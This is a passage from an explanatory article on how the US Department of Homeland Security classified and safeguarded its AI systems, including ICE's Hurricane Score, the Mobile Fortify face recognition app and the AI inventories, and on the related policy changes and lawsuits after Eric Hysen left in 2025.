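Just Security found the same reliance on human review in DHS's assessment of a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing. DHS decided the tool was not rights-impacting, partly because staff would not use it alone for material vital to someone's rights. But officers might still use it to explain a deadline, and a person who misses the deadline because of a bad translation could lose a right. The case for exemption was clearer for a USCIS tool that warns people applying online for a work permit if their photo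 is too poor to print. Applicants can ignore the warning, and it does not affect the decision on their application.

### The Hurricane Score

ICE releases some people from detention on condition that they check in through monitoring technology. Its Hurricane Score estimates the risk that a person will stop complying. The model learns from earlier cases and uses factors such as the person's past violations, their time in the program and whether they have a travel document. Scores run from 1 to 5, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent about a letter Hysen sent to Just Futures Law in October 2024. A higher score leads to more intensive case management and potentially more surveillance, according to Just Security.

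Hysen classed the Hurricane Score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions. This is hard to reconcile with his decision on the towers. In both cases the AI informed a person who then decided, but he classed only the score as rights-impacting. One way to make the decisions consistent is to distinguish between detecting a person and judging one. An officer can check a detection by looking at the image, but can't check a 4-in-5 risk of absconding by looking at the person. This distinction is reasonable, and Hysen's remark about smuggling groups suggests he had something like it in mind, but the memo doesn't mention it.

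The classification led to more testing. During the review, DHS found that ICE had not sufficiently tested the score for bias, so Hysen's team worked with ICE to compare scores with records of who had absconded and to check whether accuracy varied by age, gender or nation of origin. He reported that it did not vary meaningfully, that ICE would keep testing and that the score now met every requirement of M-24-10.

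This is the best evidence that the review had a practical effect. It also shows the risk in the 27 determinations, because a similar gap in one of those systems could have gone unnoticed.

Hysen published no figures from the bias tests, and a score that is equally accurate for two groups can still harm one more than the other. Suppose the score is wrong for 10 of every 100 people in each group, but the wrong scores are all too high in the first group and all too low in the second. The score is 90 percent accurate for both groups, but only people in the first group face extra monitoring by mistake.

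Scores based on past violations could also reinforce themselves. ICE may notice more violations by people it watches more closely, which would raise their scores and lead to even closer monitoring. This could happen within every demographic group, so Hysen's tests might not detect it. No published evidence shows whether it does happen.

Just Security made a broader complaint about risks other than bias. The inventory listed the risks that the model could give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond, or perform poorly because of unrepresentative training data. The only remedies it mentioned were error analysis and performance monitoring. Hysen's explanation added detail about bias but gave no error rate. He said that ICE trained officers not to rely on any single factor, which limits the harm a wrong score can do. But New America noted that it was still unclear how much weight officers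 gave the score.

People with a score also had little chance to challenge it. Paromita Shah (2025), who directs Just Futures Law, wrote in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security’s AI Inventory* that DHS does not tell them or their lawyers what the AI produced. New America found no use in the inventory that offered a way to contest an AI-based decision. M-24-10 allowed exceptions to its rules on notice and appeals, so this does not prove that DHS broke them. But Hysen did not say which exception applied to the Hurricane Score, or how ICE met the rules if none did.

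### The Risk Classification Assessment

ICE uses another tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), after it arrests someone for an immigration violation. The RCA rates the danger the person poses to the public and the risk that they will flee, based on information such as criminal history, ties to the community and special vulnerabilities. In certain cases, it then recommends whether to detain them. An officer makes the decision and a supervisor reviews it.

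Hysen concluded that the RCA was not AI, so DHS left it out of the inventory. ICE staff had done the same assessment on paper, and the software applied ICE's existing rules without learning from data. OMB had excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Commenters had asked OMB to cover automated decision systems explicitly, but it declined because such systems don't always use AI.

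Shah still described the RCA as "seemingly" AI-powered. But Hysen's conclusion follows from the memo if his account of the software is right. It also fits GAO's criticism that DHS had listed things as AI that were not.

The rule oddly required safeguards for the Hurricane Score, which affects how closely ICE monitors people it has already released, but not for the RCA, which helps decide whether ICE detains people. A badly chosen fixed rule can do as much harm as a badly trained model. An auditor can at least read fixed rules and find mistakes, but this helps the public only if someone outside ICE gets to see them. Hysen replied that the RCA remained subject to the department's ordinary IT, privacy and civil rights oversight, which the inspector general soon criticized for weak processes.

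### What the public could see, and when

The new inventory had 54 data fields for each use, up from 17 in 2023, but many were empty. New America found that DHS had left three important questions unanswered in 90 percent of cases: whether the AI had harmful effects, how DHS reduced disparities between groups and how people could appeal. Shah found contract numbers that didn't match any order and entries that didn't name a vendor.

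CBP gave the least useful answers about risk. According to Just Security, it gave the same statement for every deployed system that affected rights or safety and had no extension: it had identified and reduced the risks, but the details might be sensitive. One of these systems was CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers that was already well known for its failures, including trouble recognizing darker-skinned faces. DHS had published extensive details about the app's AI months earlier, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing information.

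The timing also limited what outsiders could do. Just Futures Law and 140 organizations it led had asked DHS to cancel or suspend non-compliant AI by the December deadline. Shah said pressure from civil rights groups had ended some programs, and noted that by the end of 2024 DHS had shut down Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for signs of fraud in asylum claims. But Shah complained that DHS had hidden many of its AI uses until the last days of the Biden administration.

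In Hysen's defense, DHS published its inventory on time. OMB had set a deadline of 16 December, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*. DHS had also met civil rights groups in July and October, and Hysen had answered Just Futures Law by letter. But neither the deadline nor these exchanges explain why DHS could not publish the proposed determinations for comment before he made them final. Hysen scheduled public webinars on the inventory for the week it came out, two weeks after the safeguards took effect and five weeks before the administration left office.

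## What happened to Hysen's work after he left in January 2025?

Hysen left DHS in January 2025, the month the Biden administration ended. Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* gives the month but not the day. The CIO is appointed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS taps Antoine McCord for top tech post*, and a new administration normally picks its own people for such jobs.

### His successors

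David Larrimore, the technology chief who had described the department's data as garbage, took over the AI work. DHS combined his post with that of chief AI officer, and he led about 150 employees and contractors until he left on 25 April 2025. Antoine McCord, a former Marine who had worked in intelligence and the private sector, had started as the new CIO in March, with an IT budget of about $11 billion.

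The sources disagree about who was chief AI officer that spring. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* dates McCord's appointment to March, but Nextgov/FCW still called Larrimore chief AI officer when he left in late April. McCord may have received the title while Larrimore kept doing the work.

McCord held both posts until August 2026. *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Schutt then became acting CIO. Schutt is a software engineer who helped develop the Republican fundraising platform WinRed and later worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In October 2026 it was still unclear whether he was also chief AI officer, so the public could not tell who at DHS was responsible for deciding which systems need safeguards.

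McCord and Schutt also took charge of the Office of Biometric Identity Management, which keeps the department's central store of fingerprints and face images. Hysen's biographies do not mention this job. Directive 026-11 required the CIO to approve uses of face recognition, and a CIO who also runs a database used for face recognition has one more reason to approve them.

By April 2025, DHS was reportedly looking to cut Hysen's AI Corps. It is unclear what happened to the AI Task Force, whose term could have lapsed without an announcement.

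### New rules with the same test

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 when he took office. Agencies still had to publish inventories because a 2020 order from his first term required them, and Congress later wrote that requirement into law. In April 2025 his budget office issued its own memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a passage telling agency leaders that innovation must not come "at the expense of the American people or any violations of their trust". This is close to Hysen's argument that an agency that alarms the public will lose permission to use AI.

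The memo kept chief AI officers and set up a council for them. It merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The memo also presumes that certain uses are high-impact but lets agency officials decide that a particular system is not. Hysen's method for exempting systems therefore survived almost intact, and it still depends on the vague phrase "a principal basis".

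The required safeguards also overlap heavily with the old ones. They include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). FedScoop's list does not include M-24-10's requirements to look for disparities between demographic groups and to notify people of adverse decisions.

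The new compliance deadline, 3 April 2026, had more immediate effects. It was sixteen months after the old one, so an agency could launch a high-impact tool in the spring of 2025 and run it for almost a year before it had to finish the safeguards.

### The missing face recognition directive

Directive 026-11 was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared shortly afterward, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Removing the directive from the website does not by itself repeal it, but DHS was unable to confirm that it was still official policy when asked by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, who were examining TSA's use of face recognition, Biometric Update reported. Their May 2025 report recommended that DHS restore the directive or issue something similar.

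Twenty-five civil liberties groups asked the department's chief privacy officer the same question in November, in a letter that EPIC (2025) published. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, alleging that it had rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. EPIC (2026) made a similar allegation in a court complaint that July.

Some reporting supports the allegation. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS removed department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled centralized privacy reviews before approving a new face recognition app. The directive was the main such limit, so it probably no longer applies.

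### Mobile Fortify

The app was Mobile Fortify, which ICE and CBP agents began using in May 2025, according to the department's inventory. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the photo to the service CBP uses to match travelers' faces. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). By early 2026, agents had used the app in the field about 100,000 times.

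According to an internal DHS privacy analysis obtained by the news site 404 Media, ICE gives people no opportunity to decline. DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, including those that match nobody and those of US citizens.

Some of this would not have broken Hysen's directive. It let citizens refuse face recognition only for certain uses outside law enforcement, so agents making an immigration stop could probably have scanned them even if they objected. As far as published summaries show, it also set no general limit on how long DHS could keep a photo.

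The clearer conflict is over how agents use a match. The directive barred enforcement action based solely on a match and required human examiners to review possible matches first. But ICE agents can apparently treat a match as settling a person's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it, according to the letter EPIC published, which relied on 404 Media's reporting. The letter's signers pointed out that CBP, which built the app, checks identity documents when a match is in doubt. On the street, the agent who takes the photo may also be the only person who judges the result.

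The directive also required the department's privacy and civil rights offices to review each new use. For Mobile Fortify, privacy officers at CBP and ICE agreed the app required a privacy impact assessment but decided existing paperwork was enough. One of the assessments they relied on covered people ICE was already investigating or trying to deport, but agents can use the app on anyone they encounter.

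The complaint by Illinois and Chicago alleges, for example, that masked agents stopped two teenagers riding bikes near a high school and demanded proof of citizenship. One boy said he was 16 and a US citizen but had no ID on him. One agent asked another, "Can you do facial?", and the second agent pointed a phone at the boy's face. No court has tested this allegation.

DHS has said little in its own defense. When 404 Media asked about face recognition, the department replied that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". According to the privacy analysis, agents use the app because they don't know a person's citizenship when they first meet them and need to find out. A correct match could help a citizen who isn't carrying papers and might otherwise spend hours in custody.

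That benefit depends on how often the app is right, and Biometric Update noted that DHS had not published data on its performance in the field. The tests from Hysen's time are weak evidence about photos taken on the street. If the app named the wrong person in one scan out of a hundred, then over 100,000 scans about 1,000 people would each face an armed agent looking at someone else's record.

DHS classed the app as high-impact, accepting that its output can be a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights. In January 2026, eight months after agents began using the app, ICE still had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plan and had no adequate fail-safe or appeal process. Under the new memo, ICE had until April to finish.

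DHS has also planned to give the technology to local police forces that have agreed to help enforce immigration law. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported on a DHS document setting out the plan, and Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that it could reach more than a thousand agencies. It was unclear how DHS would train their officers or audit their searches.

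### The court cases

On 30 November 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the Illinois and Chicago lawsuit without deciding whether the biometric scans were lawful. The suit challenged the whole Operation Midway Blitz enforcement campaign, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) listed a "Biometric Scanning Policy" among several allegedly unlawful policies. Ellis ruled that the state and city lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had sued in January, after many of the agents had left, which made any future harm speculative. She added that she "does not condone" the administration's actions, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

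The plaintiffs have until 1 February 2027 to refile (Miller, 2026, *Isabel's afternoon roundup*). Ellis urged them to narrow the case to policies that directly concern them and that agents are still enforcing. Face scanning could meet that test if the plaintiffs can show that agents still do it in Illinois.

A federal judge in Maine also left the main question open in March 2026, refusing to issue a temporary restraining order against DHS in a suit by residents who say it collected their biometric and personal data while they observed and recorded immigration operations. The judge found that the suit "raises serious constitutional issues" but that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win, according to *TRO Denied In Putative Class Suit Over Government's Biometric Data Collection* (Mealey's, 2026).

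A judge in Oregon issued a preliminary injunction in a case about warrantless immigration arrests. Testimony and court findings indicated that a face recognition tool and a map-based app called Elite had contributed to the arrests, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

### The inventory after Hysen

DHS published its next full inventory on 28 January 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses, of which 86 were for law enforcement. CBP had 83 of the total and ICE had 51, nearly double its number a year earlier. FedScoop counted 205 active uses, which is closer to what Hysen had reported in December 2024:

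| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| Uses that needed safeguards | 39 | 51 |
| Presumed to need them, but exempted | 27 | 46 |

The comparison is rough because the categories changed and Hysen's figure of 39 included planned uses. The older inventories were also incomplete. The inspector general found that DHS had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system.

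FedScoop described the new inventory as making heavy use of exemptions. But Hysen had exempted about 41 percent of presumed uses, and his successors exempted about 47 percent, assuming that all the uses that needed safeguards also came from the presumed categories. DHS usually gave much the same reason under both, that the AI only supported a decision and was not a principal basis for it.

One of the exempted systems was Palantir's ELITE, apparently the app in the Oregon case. It uses generative AI to help deportation officers pull information from records such as warrants. DHS said ELITE was not high-impact because it produced only standardized addresses. This resembles Hysen's reasoning about the surveillance towers and has the same weakness. An address can determine where officers go and therefore whom they arrest, even if an officer makes each arrest decision. It is unclear how DHS now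 classes the towers and whether CBP met the February 2025 deadline Hysen had set for them.

The Hurricane Score was still in use in January 2026, and DHS classed it as high-impact. Its entry, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *Hurricane Score*, partly explained why people could not appeal, a question Hysen had left open. The stated reason was that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled it out. This stock answer covers three very different reasons, and only a legal bar would have left ICE with no choice. The entry also listed the chief AI officer, who had not built the model but whose job included promoting AI, as the independent reviewer.

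ICE had retired the score by July, after more than seven years of use. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped officers as intended. If so, testing the score for fairness was not enough, and ICE should also have tested whether it improved officers' decisions.

DHS listed the retirement in an updated inventory it posted in July, about three months after the compliance deadline. The department had now filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, asked what had happened to the systems between April and July, when the memo required agencies to stop using any that did not comply.

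Some of the changes made the inventory less informative. CBP decided, without giving a reason, that a mobile identity tool for travelers was no longer high-impact, and deleted what it had written about the tool's safeguards. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so calling a working system a pilot can have much the same effect as finding that it is not high-impact.

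In at least one case, DHS became stricter than it was under Hysen. His review had found that ICE's real-time translation tool, then in development, was not rights-impacting. The July inventory classified what appears to be the same tool as high-impact and listed its vendor, risks and protections. ICE had been using it since June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed it in operation.

### Hysen after government

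Hysen became Chief AI and Transformation Officer for Salesforce's legal, government, compliance and public affairs teams, where he works with the company's president and chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles. In a LinkedIn post quoted by GovCon Wire, he said he would use advanced AI across those teams while "setting the standard for strong governance and ethical innovation".

He also said he looked forward to working with public-sector customers on their use of AI. His comments since leaving DHS, to Jou and about the January 2025 test results, suggest he still wants agencies to use face recognition within strict limits.
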